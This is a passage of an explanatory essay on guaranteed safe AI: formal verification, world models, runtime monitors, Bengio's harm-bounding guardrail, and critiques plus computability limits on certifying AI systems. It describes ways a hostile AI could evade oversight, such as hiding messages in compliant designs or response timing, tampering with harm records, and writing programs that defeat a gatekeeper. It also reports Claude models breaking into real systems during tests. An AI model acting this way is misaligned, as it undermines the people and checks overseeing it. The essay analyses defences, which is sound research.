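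The three scales are separate, and a high level on one cannot make up for a low level on another. A level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model would yield a rigorous proof about a simulator that nobody understands. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to show that a new molecule is harmless, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Engineers can use different levels within one system, for instance by modelling its sensors more rigorously than the people around it.

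### Known and unknown odds

Critics object that no model can capture the real world in enough detail. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a world model can be vague as long as it is true. One example is checking whether a virus can infect people. Predicting how often a particular patient will cough would require an impossible amount of data. But a virus has to enter human cells to infect them, so a verifier could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of those cells, and if no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect a human.

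This is an over-approximation because it treats every virus that might enter a cell as dangerous, so it would block some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells. Its scope is also narrow, because a virus that cannot infect people could still destroy a wheat harvest. Ammann says the full plan is too hard for current technology.

Over-approximation also helps with uncertainty that probabilities represent poorly. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road. Its maker knows from long experience how often its brakes fail, so the model can represent that uncertainty, often called Bayesian, with a probability. But nobody knows how often drivers will slow down for the robot. Uncertainty without known odds is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

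Suppose the chance of a collision is 1 in 100,000 if the driver slows down and 1 in 1,000 if not. An engineer who guesses that half of drivers slow down will calculate an average risk of about 1 in 2,000. If drivers then learn that the robot always gives way and stop slowing down, the real risk will be twice that. Using the worse case instead gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, whatever drivers do. For this reason, the world model in the formal definition returns a set of probability distributions instead of one. The set contains a distribution for each possibility without known odds. Each distribution describes the risks that do have known odds, and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

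However, if the set includes drivers who aim for the robot, the robot may never be allowed to cross. Engineers therefore have to leave some behaviour out of the model to make the robot useful, and the guarantee will not cover that behaviour.

### A hundred steps or a thousand

A guarantee also weakens with time if its model might be wrong. As in the battery example, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of a model error at any step. The bound comes from multiplying the chances that the model is right at each step, given that it was right at every earlier step.

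If ε is 0.001, the bound is 0.99 for 10 steps, 0.90 for 100 and 0.37 for 1,000. Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε given that every earlier step went well. If engineers know only that the overall chance of an error at each step is at most ε, they can guarantee only 1 − nε, which is 0.90 for 100 steps but zero for 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time. When the time is up, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Short periods also make the proof easier. If a system chooses among ten actions at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten actions but only a hundred sequences of two. Each new proof can also start from fresh measurements instead of old predictions.

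Dividing the time into shorter periods does not by itself make the system safer. Ten periods of 100 steps, each with a 0.90 chance of staying safe, give the same 0.37 chance overall as one period of 1,000 steps. Re-verification reduces the total risk only if people or monitors gather new information between periods. If they catch nine out of ten model errors before any harm occurs, ε effectively falls to 0.0001, and the system has a 0.90 chance of staying safe for all 1,000 steps.

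If any model error could cause a catastrophe, ε has to meet the same limit of one in ten billion as the AI system in the earlier example, and confirming that by observation would again take about 30 billion trials. Engineers can collect some of this evidence more safely by comparing a grid model with decades of records from the ordinary grid than by testing the AI system. But those records do not show what happens when a powerful AI system runs the grid in new ways.

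### A backup that only has to brake

Switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring a system to a safe state. Ammann describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which the backup also makes the proof much simpler. Engineers need only prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the AI controller will leave the system in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can still reach safety. They do not have to prove that the controller is always safe.

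A warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at its top speed of 4 metres per second. An AI system steers it in half-second steps, and the robot covers at most 2 metres in each. The backup can only brake, and needs 4 metres to stop the robot. When the wall is 7 metres away, the AI system can safely steer for one more step, because the robot will still be at least 5 metres from the wall. After a second step it might be only 3 metres away, too close to stop in time, so the backup takes over after the first step and stops the robot at least a metre from the wall.

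The engineers have relied only on the robot's top speed and braking distance, and have proved nothing about the neural network that steers it. The braking distance is part of the world model, so it has to allow for a wet floor. If braking is half as strong on a wet floor, the robot needs 8 metres to stop and the backup has to take over much sooner.

This design also shortens the specification, because engineers only have to describe the states from which the backup can recover, rather than define safety completely. It works best for machines that can stop, land or return to an earlier setting. A backup can't make a secret private again after an AI system has published it, so in such cases the check has to block the action itself.

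### Proofs down to the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want proofs to cover the physical machines as well as the AI system's decisions, partly because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. They propose "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that runs only such code. A drone would check a proof before taking off, and a graphics processor would check one before running an AI program. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys.

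Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders its DNA from a laboratory and spreads it with drones. The AI program, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. In a comment on Ammann's defence, Omohundro explains that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser cannot make anything else. This is much easier to prove because it avoids Ammann's problem of predicting which viruses are dangerous, but the board has to judge every sequence, and researchers have to wait for it to approve new ones.

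Tegmark and Omohundro expected most deployed programs to be ordinary code, because they considered neural networks too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and other AI systems would translate these into code. They expected the translation to lose little performance, which seems optimistic for language models, whose knowledge may not reduce to simple rules. They do seem to have been right that AI would make proofs much easier to write, since Philipp's agents proved tens of thousands of obligations about security software.

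In their paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call this approach the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI at or above the human level in every area. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory can be proved from that theory. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it. They warn that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find and exploit it.

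The first step is correct for a finite system with a complete description, because checking every state would amount to a proof. But such a proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store, so a failure to find one does not show that the system is unsafe. An attacker may also be unable to find a flaw that exists. For example, every encrypted message has a key that opens it, but good encryption still works because searching for the key would take too long. The argument gives a reason to prefer proofs when attackers are very capable, since they can search faster, but it does not show that other methods can't work.

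### The most worried member of the committee

Bengio has focused on bounding the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he describes ordinary tests as "spot checks" and proposes estimating the risk of each action just before the AI system takes it.

Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of advisers, one of whom has the correct theory. Suppose there are five equally credible advisers. Four put the chance that an action causes harm at 1%, and the fifth puts it at 40%. The average is 8.8%, so a rule that blocks actions when the average is above 10% would allow this one, which would be a serious mistake if the fifth adviser is right. A rule that uses the highest estimate instead would block the action, and it never underestimates the risk as long as one of the five is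 right.

In practice there may be infinitely many theories, and some of them are absurd. The method therefore starts with a prior, a probability for each theory before any data arrive, and updates it as observations come in. It then ranks the theories by their updated probability. A theory stays on the committee if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

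true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm according to any theory on the committee.

A smaller δ gives a stronger guarantee but requires a smaller α, which adds theories to the committee and makes it more cautious.

An experiment tested the method on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features bring a reward. There are 1,024 possible theories of the rule, all equally likely at the start. Too large a reward causes an explosion that ends the game, so profit conflicts with safety. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. Explosions were few when α was close to 0, but so were rewards, because the guardrail rejected almost everything. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average of all theories.

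Guaranteeing the bound with 95% probability in this game requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At values that small, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. With a larger α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of options with a 50% chance of exploding, which are the cases where a guardrail matters most.

The game also shows why limiting the risk of each action is not enough. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93%. When the limit was 10%, many games ended in explosions even with a guardrail that used the true theory.

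Caution also has an advantage over averaging when an AI system might tamper with the record of harm. The theories "this causes harm" and "this causes recorded harm" fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the record. If α is small enough, both theories will very probably still be in the set the guardrail checks when that happens. The guardrail can therefore treat the first attempt at tampering as harmful, even though its data contains no earlier examples.

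The theorem applies only if the true theory is on the original list with a probability above zero. In the game, the researchers wrote the list themselves. For the real world, Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open. One is how to compute the probabilities of theories too large to write out in full. A neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, so another problem is how to stop an AI agent from learning to exploit the network's mistakes.

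### A predictor with no stake in the answer

If a neural network estimates the danger of an action, people need to know that it has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would make predictions without pursuing any goal and could check the actions AI agents plan. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for the safety of the Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor.

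Two features of the Predictor's training are meant to keep it honest. First, the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it makes a prediction, so it gains nothing by making a forecast come true. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can cause a panic that makes the bank fail, so a system rewarded for forecasts that came true could learn to cause panics.

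A guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how much answering a question would raise the odds of harm compared with not answering, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A dangerous Predictor could pass this check only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor, assuming that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not favour them.

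A simplified calculation shows why they expect dangerous Predictors to be rare. If a harmful scheme needs 100 particular errors, and each has an independent 50% chance of occurring, the chance that all of them occur is less than one in 10³⁰. But this result depends heavily on the errors being independent. A single bias, such as a general tendency to trust official reports, could produce many of them at once and make the scheme far more likely.

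LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If so, this guarantee would not weaken as the Predictor became more capable. But it covers only the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the behaviour of agents that people build on top of it. A more accurate Predictor would also be more useful to someone planning an attack. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the available evidence, so something hazardous can still count as safe if the evidence does not reveal the hazard. They also list requirements for preparing the training data but do not give a finished method.

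### ARIA's plan for a working example

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a practical version, with Dalrymple as programme director. In the original design, AI systems would help experts write a world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. Experts would audit the world model. A backup controller with stronger guarantees but poorer performance would take over whenever the verifier could not approve the main controller.

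Dalrymple aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 7 to 9, so the lower end of these targets fell just short of a strong guarantee. The first applications had to be in areas where scientists already understood the basics, small initial differences did not make the outcome unpredictable, and there was an existing method to compare with. Candidates included balancing the electricity grid, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

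The programme also had an economic goal. Dalrymple argued that countries and companies might agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and gave them more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. These thresholds come from a simplified model of how rivals would behave, and the 5% threshold allows for the possibility that guaranteed systems might do only a small part of what AI could do. ARIA later changed the programme's direction.

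### What Ammann claims and gives up

Ammann claims that guaranteed safe AI suits a band of capability. The band starts at systems that can significantly help criminals or terrorists cause large-scale harm. Systems in this band may be able to manipulate the people who talk to them, copy themselves to other computers or improve themselves, and Ammann thinks current safety methods are probably inadequate for them. The band ends at systems that can discover and exploit new laws of physics purely by computation. A proof that relies on known physics could not rule out what such a system might do.

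Within this band, the aim is to contain a system and still get useful work out of it, without having to change its goals. A hostile system could hide a message in a design that meets every safety rule. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. For example, engineers could ask for the cheapest delivery schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The system could then only give that schedule or refuse, which conveys at most one bit, unless it can also signal through its response time. Most design problems have many acceptable answers, so engineers would often have to settle for limiting how much information the choice among them could carry.

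The approach fits well-understood, non-chaotic areas such as power grids, supply chains and some research processes. Ammann also hopes that proofs will secure software and other critical infrastructure, which would limit the damage any hostile AI could do, including an unverified one.

Ammann excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach also poorly suits problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their behaviour averages out, as electricity demand does across a city. It does not try to give an AI system good values. These concessions make the claim easier to defend, but they leave out some of the most widely used AI systems.

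Ammann proposes widening the scope of guarantees by using the same tools to build many narrow systems, each with its own guarantee. This could cover a large part of the economy without a proof about any general-purpose AI. However, systems that are each proved safe could still cause harm as a group, like the chargers that together overload the local power supply. Ruling that out would require a model of all of them.

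## The view that proofs cannot cover the physical and social world

Several critics doubt that anyone can write a world model good enough to support proofs about real harm, whether the model describes one virus or a whole economy. Andrew Dickson published the most detailed version of this view in 2024, and much of Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a program-testing tool with about a million users and attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their framework. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a world model leaves the safety problem unsolved, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, is mainly concerned about situations that nobody foresaw.

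These critics object to extending formal verification to the physical and social world, not to formal verification itself. They point out that a proof concerns symbols and rules. Mathematicians can prove things about chess because its rules are complete, but biology and social life have no complete rules. Nobody can use the equations of physics to calculate the course of an infection, even though those equations cover almost everything in daily life.

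### The chip and the landing

Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021. During the descent, a camera photographed the ground, and a navigation computer matched the pictures to a stored map so the lander could steer away from cliffs and boulders. Dickson says engineers verified the onboard software, but that nobody proved anything about the landing itself.

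The proof was even narrower than that. According to Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used formal tools on the design of one chip in the navigation computer. The chip timed the sensor readings and processed the images. Different parts of it run on different clocks, and a signal that crosses between them at the wrong instant can leave a circuit in an unpredictable state. The engineers checked for such faults and also searched every state the design could reach, which simulation cannot do. Their result holds for all "legal" inputs, so it assumes the chip receives the kind of data its designers expected, and it does not cover the parachute, the wind or the accuracy of the map.

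In JPL's *Landing NASA's Mars 2020 Rover with Terrain Relative Navigation* (2019), an engineer puts the chance of a safe landing at 80 to 85% without the navigation system and 99% with it. The proof helped only by ruling out some of the ways that system could fail. NASA used a simulation program from earlier Mars missions to predict how the whole landing would go. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) later compared its predictions with flight data. Confirming the 99% figure from landings alone would take about 300 in a row without a failure, and Perseverance's was only the ninth success.

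The lander's engineers used the kind of model that Ammann defends, one that is true without being exact. They did not have to forecast the wind on the day, because they had a statistical model of the pressures, densities, temperatures and winds the craft might meet, which *Post-flight Analysis of Atmospheric Properties from Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* describes. The lander also had to touch down within 60 metres of its chosen target. According to *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, engineers divided this allowance among targeting, knowledge and control errors. If each error stays below 20 metres, for example, the total cannot exceed 60, whatever the exact errors are.

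Such limits help only if they are true. In 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost a Mars lander called Schiaparelli. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* explains that after the parachute opened, the craft briefly spun faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The resulting error spread through the navigation software, which calculated that the craft was several metres underground while it was still falling. The thrusters switched off, and the lander hit the surface at about 150 metres per second. BBC's *Schiaparelli* lists insufficient modelling of the parachute among the causes. If engineers had proved the software correct for every spin within the sensor's range, the proof would have been valid, but the lander would still have crashed.

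The investigators believed that other checks could have saved the craft even after the false reading. A runtime monitor would have needed only the rule that a falling lander cannot be below the ground, not a model of the parachute. Ammann's replies therefore work fairly well for a Mars landing, where engineers understand the physics, a few numbers describe the state of the craft, and no adversary is trying to make it crash. But the engineers estimated only a 99% chance that the whole landing would succeed, which is neither a proof nor close to the standard for passenger aircraft.

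### When a limit stops being useful

Dickson also argues that a model is of little use without detailed data about the starting conditions, which are often impossible to measure. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes and show the brain at only one moment.

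Ammann answers that only exact predictions need exact data. The battery proof, for instance, needed only a range for the starting temperature.

Whether a range is enough depends on whether small differences grow or shrink over time. Suppose a sensor measures a temperature to within 0.1 degrees. If differences shrink by half every hour, the verifier can predict later temperatures even more precisely. If they double every hour, the uncertainty grows to about 100 degrees after ten hours. The predicted range is still sound, because it contains the true temperature, but it is vacuous, meaning that it no longer rules out anything that matters.

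Some sound over-approximations are useful, such as the limit given by a warehouse robot's braking distance. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far, in a comment on Ammann's post, by dismissing as "risible" the claim that sound over-approximations can avoid being vacuous. The objection is much stronger for epidemics, markets and political arguments, where one person's action can set off thousands of others.

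Modellers can also leave out detail that does not matter. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but three extra springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the error this introduces. A table-tennis robot doesn't need one, because a bad shot loses at most a point. If a bad shot could kill someone, engineers would have to prove how far the springs can differ from real rubber, including old or damp rubber.

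### Ninety thousand pairs of proteins

The two sides disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists still do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argues that nobody could predict a new virus's effects precisely without simulating the virus and a human body together for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced whole-cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

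Omohundro avoids this problem by having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences. Ammann tries to solve part of it with a test of whether a virus can enter human cells, which would need far less computing than simulating a body. If a virus makes 30 proteins and human cells carry 3,000 kinds of surface protein, a verifier must examine 90,000 pairs, each in a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius.

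A test can show that a virus cannot infect people only if it includes every way the virus could enter their cells. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that included only proteins would miss how they enter. Dengue viruses can enter immune cells with the help of antibodies from an earlier infection, which link the virus to the cell. A verifier that compared viral proteins with surface proteins two at a time would miss this route too. Biologists know about both routes and could add them to the model, but they could not add a route that nobody has discovered, which is why Hatfield-Dodds stresses that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated.

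The test must also be right about each pair. Suppose it wrongly clears 1% of the viruses that can infect people. That error rate would be impressive in most of biology, but an attacker who used AI to design 500 infectious viruses could expect five to pass. Biologists could reduce such errors by flagging every pair that shows even a slight attraction, but the test would then block more harmless sequences.

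Even a perfect test of viral entry would miss several kinds of harm besides damage to crops and animals. Cholera bacteria can kill people without entering their cells. Dickson points out that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to put a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A virus that cannot infect people when a laboratory orders it may also gain that ability by mutating, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover everything the virus might evolve into.

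A broader test for proteins that attach to the cell surface would flag other useful sequences besides gene therapies, including insulin, which works by attaching to a surface protein, and vaccines that contain the protein a virus uses to enter cells.

To let useful sequences through, Ammann suggests developing an antibody against each flagged protein. Machines would refuse to make a protein only if no antibody could neutralise it. Clinics could produce the antibodies on site, and a monitoring system would check large numbers of biological samples for the flagged sequences. Ammann calls this a "civilisational immune system" and says it is too hard for current technology.

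This plan would change what the guarantee covers. A machine could then make a protein that helps a virus enter human cells, and people's safety would depend on clinics having enough of the right antibody in time. During the Covid pandemic, new variants escaped most of the antibody drugs that doctors had used against earlier ones.

Ammann's test could be a good filter for known routes of infection, but it cannot be used to prove that a new sequence is harmless. Omohundro's list allows a firmer guarantee, but the board that writes the list faces the same gaps in biological knowledge.

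### A car that meets something new

Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitors in a comment but adds that they would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantees depend on assumptions, which the monitors are there to check.

The bigger difficulty is that a monitor can react only to changes it can detect. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes an open world as one with unknown ways to fail and new kinds of objects and behaviour. A self-driving car may encounter a type of vehicle that did not exist when the car was trained. To switch to a backup in time, the car has to detect that the vehicle is unfamiliar.

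*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment that shows why it is hard to detect new kinds of input. Researchers trained an image network on six classes of pictures and then showed it pictures from four new classes. The network represents each picture as a point in a space with 384 dimensions. Many of the new pictures landed among the familiar ones, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when a point is far from the familiar ones would miss them. This happened because the network had learned only the features it needed to tell the original six classes apart.

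Training on far more images helps, because the network learns features that can represent a wider range of objects. Dietterich recommends this but says no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. A monitor is more reliable when engineers know in advance which measurement, such as a battery's temperature or a lander's altitude, will reveal a fault.

Some dangers don't show up in the measurements. Suppose a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car's records will show that it kept its distance, although it did so only because the pedestrian moved. Dietterich proposes that monitors also calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. That requires a model of cause and effect, which could itself be wrong.

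Ammann quotes Dietterich's conclusion that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a system would have to know exactly how much it does not know. This is convincing for any guarantee that depends on recognising what is nearby, but engineers can sometimes avoid that dependence. A 30-kilogram delivery robot whose motor cannot drive it faster than one metre per second carries at most 15 joules of kinetic energy on level ground, about as much as a 1.5-kilogram bag of flour after falling one metre. This limit holds even if the vision system misclassifies a child as a bin. But the proof covers only the force of a collision, and the robot could still block a fire exit. The limit also makes the robot slow, and a more capable machine would be harder to limit so simply.

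### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Even if someone proved that a DNA synthesiser can make only permitted sequences, a buyer would still need to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. Dickson points out that its wiring could differ from the design, or its maker could have hidden a backdoor in it. To rule this out, inspectors might have to take the machine apart, which would give them a chance to tamper with it. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot even see the computer that answers them.

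Ammann's answer is cryptographic authentication. In a typical scheme, a secure chip contains a secret key. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key. A user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the proof. If someone has changed even one character of the program, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ.

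This works well for software, because two copies of a program can be identical in every bit. It works less well for the physical machine, because the user still has to trust that the factory built the secure chip correctly and that nobody has extracted its key. Ammann agrees that people need separate reasons to trust the hardware. This can still be an improvement, since inspectors may find it easier to watch one chip factory than thousands of data centres.

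Authentication also confirms a machine's identity but not its condition. It can prove that a robot is running the approved program even when the robot's brakes are too worn to stop it within the distance the world model allows. Dickson therefore expects guarantees about physical systems to need thorough, continuous inspections, which AI companies may refuse. These inspections make the approach more burdensome but don't rule it out, since airlines already accept regular inspections of their aircraft. The burden grows with the number and variety of machines that an AI system controls.

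### What people do with the answer

Social harm is even harder to model. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot will never misinform people. The same answer might end up in a private email, a social media post or a political speech, and the developer cannot know which. A true statement or a real photograph can also mislead people when it appears out of context. A model would therefore have to include readers and what they already believe. Ammann has conceded that the framework does not suit chatbots.

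A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person, and then limiting the AI system's output to that number. Nobody knows the right number, and it may depend on how quickly the messages arrive. An ordinary conversation would probably exceed any limit low enough to be safe.

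People can also turn a safe system into a different one. Some supporters of formal methods want AI systems to remain tools that answer questions and have no goals of their own. Hatfield-Dodds replies that someone will soon ask such a tool which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A few lines of code that repeat the question turn the tool into an agent. A proof about the tool would not cover this agent unless the proof's world model had included users who do this.

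The organisation that runs a system is part of its surroundings too. Dietterich, following the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, says people must keep restoring safety after disturbances such as budget cuts, staff losses and new hazards. If a company dismisses the team that investigates a monitor's alarms, the monitor may still work perfectly, but nobody will act on them. Engineers could list adequate staffing among a proof's assumptions, but they have no equation that predicts whether next year's budget will cover it.

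AI could help people write larger models, though Dickson expected it to help much more with proofs than with models and specifications. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will suggest parts of a world model and find surprising cases that it gets wrong. But Ammann wants people to be able to audit the finished model, because an untrustworthy AI system could hide mistakes in it. How fast experts can check a model therefore limits how much of the world it can safely cover. They may be able to check a model of a power grid, but almost certainly not a model of everywhere a general-purpose agent might act.

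### Every method assumes something

Ammann's broadest reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions, and that guaranteed safe AI at least requires people to write theirs down. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects proofs merely because they rest on assumptions, but a weaker one to Hatfield-Dodds, who would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why they expect it not to. Those questions also make assumptions explicit, without the work of building a formal model. A formal model is worth building when most of the important assumptions are already known and they interact in ways that people cannot work out unaided, as they do in a power grid.

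A written assumption also needs checking. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that Claude models broke into real systems during four cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Engineers can check for an internet connection in seconds, but they have no such check for the assumption that biologists know every way a virus can enter a cell.

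Hatfield-Dodds complains in a comment that advocates talk about closed, well-understood areas when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. He adds that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann makes both and connects them by proposing to contain a powerful system and use it only for narrow tasks that people can model. This could work for an AI system that schedules power stations, but it would not satisfy a company that wants the same system to answer its customers, negotiate with its suppliers and run its laboratory.

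## The view that generality puts safety beyond certification

Some theorists argue that nobody can certify a truly general AI system as safe, even with a perfect model of the world, because there are limits to what any procedure can work out about computer programs. Gödel, Turing and others discovered these limits between the 1930s and the 1950s, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply them to AI.

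The theorems show that no procedure can judge every program correctly. They do not rule out proving a particular program safe, especially if its designers planned for a proof from the start. Some of the papers move too quickly from the general result to the claim that a particular program cannot be proved safe.

### Run this, then open the safe

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, which programs may run. One rule is that a program must never open the safe. The assistant submits a program that runs another program, Q, and opens the safe when Q finishes.

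This program is safe exactly when Q never finishes. A gatekeeper that could judge every such program could therefore determine, for any Q, whether it ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for every program.

If the gatekeeper is itself a program and always reaches a verdict, it must be wrong about at least one program. The assistant can write a program D that runs the gatekeeper on D's own code. D then opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and stops if it is "unsafe", so either verdict is wrong.

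Rice's theorem (1953) extends this result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover actions a program takes while running, such as opening a safe, but Kang and Kim (2026) prove a matching result for actions in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. Rice's theorem also doesn't cover properties of the code's text. A gatekeeper can easily check whether a program contains an instruction to open the safe, and a program without one is safe.

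Seeing a program open the safe proves that it is unsafe, but no amount of watching can prove that it will never do so. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026, is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every test, but proving it safe would also prove the conjecture.

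### One charger among all programs

The battery charger's control program belongs to a class of programs that no procedure can completely sort into safe and unsafe, yet its safety proof takes a paragraph. Kang and Kim explain that such proofs usually rest on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out a violation. The charger's invariant is that the temperature is at most 50 degrees. A reviewer can check each part of the proof using the code and the model, without following any run of the program to its end.

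Every trustworthy formal system lacks a safety proof for some safe programs. Suppose one had a proof for every safe program. A gatekeeper could then search through all possible proofs while also running the program and waiting for the safe to open. Eventually the gatekeeper would either find a proof or see the safe open, and so would always reach a correct verdict, which is impossible.

An engineer who cannot find a proof that a program is safe may be dealing with a program for which no proof exists, or may not have searched long enough. But the engineer can also replace the program with one that does the same job and is easier to prove safe. The theorems about judging all programs do not rule this out.

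### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle asks whether two rulebooks, one of permitted programs and one of forbidden ones, could together cover every program if each entry needs evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. The answer depends on the rule that decides which programs are permitted.

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
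|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

A customer who is still waiting may get an answer in the next minute, so a finite record cannot always confirm a failure to answer. Similarly, if a line in one report is missing from the other, the program may just be slower to publish it there.

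A longer rulebook still omits some safe programs. For any sound rulebook of n bits, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook omits. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never contain such evidence, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut.

A time limit makes every question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. But no faster gatekeeper can always be right, because the assistant can write a version of D that gets that gatekeeper's verdict before time runs out and then does the opposite. Real computers have finite memory, which also makes the question answerable in principle, but even 100 bits have about 10³⁰ possible states.

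Randomly generated programs rarely cause this problem. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million, and 1.6% were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs in the group of longest programs, while a test of 128 steps missed none in any group. The difficult cases are programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, which a hostile and capable AI might produce. The AI would gain little if the gatekeeper refuses every program it cannot confirm as safe, because D would then never run.

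### Sound, complete and fast

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no verifier for general AI can be sound, complete and fast enough to use. A verifier that has to cover unlimited inputs cannot be both sound and complete, by Rice's theorem. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules this out too for a verifier that has to cover every possible finite computer. For one fixed, finite system, a verifier can in principle examine every state, but in the worst case this takes far too long. Gumbau Mezquita compares this case to chess, which has a finite number of positions but too many for any computer to examine.

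The paper therefore does not rule out certifying a fixed system at one moment, given enough computation. It also leaves open the compromise that safety engineers already make, which is to give up completeness and let the verifier reject some safe systems.

A company also needs a proof only for the computers it uses, not for every possible one. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a self-modifying system might end up in any configuration, so a certificate for today's version is not enough.

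### Certifying the next version

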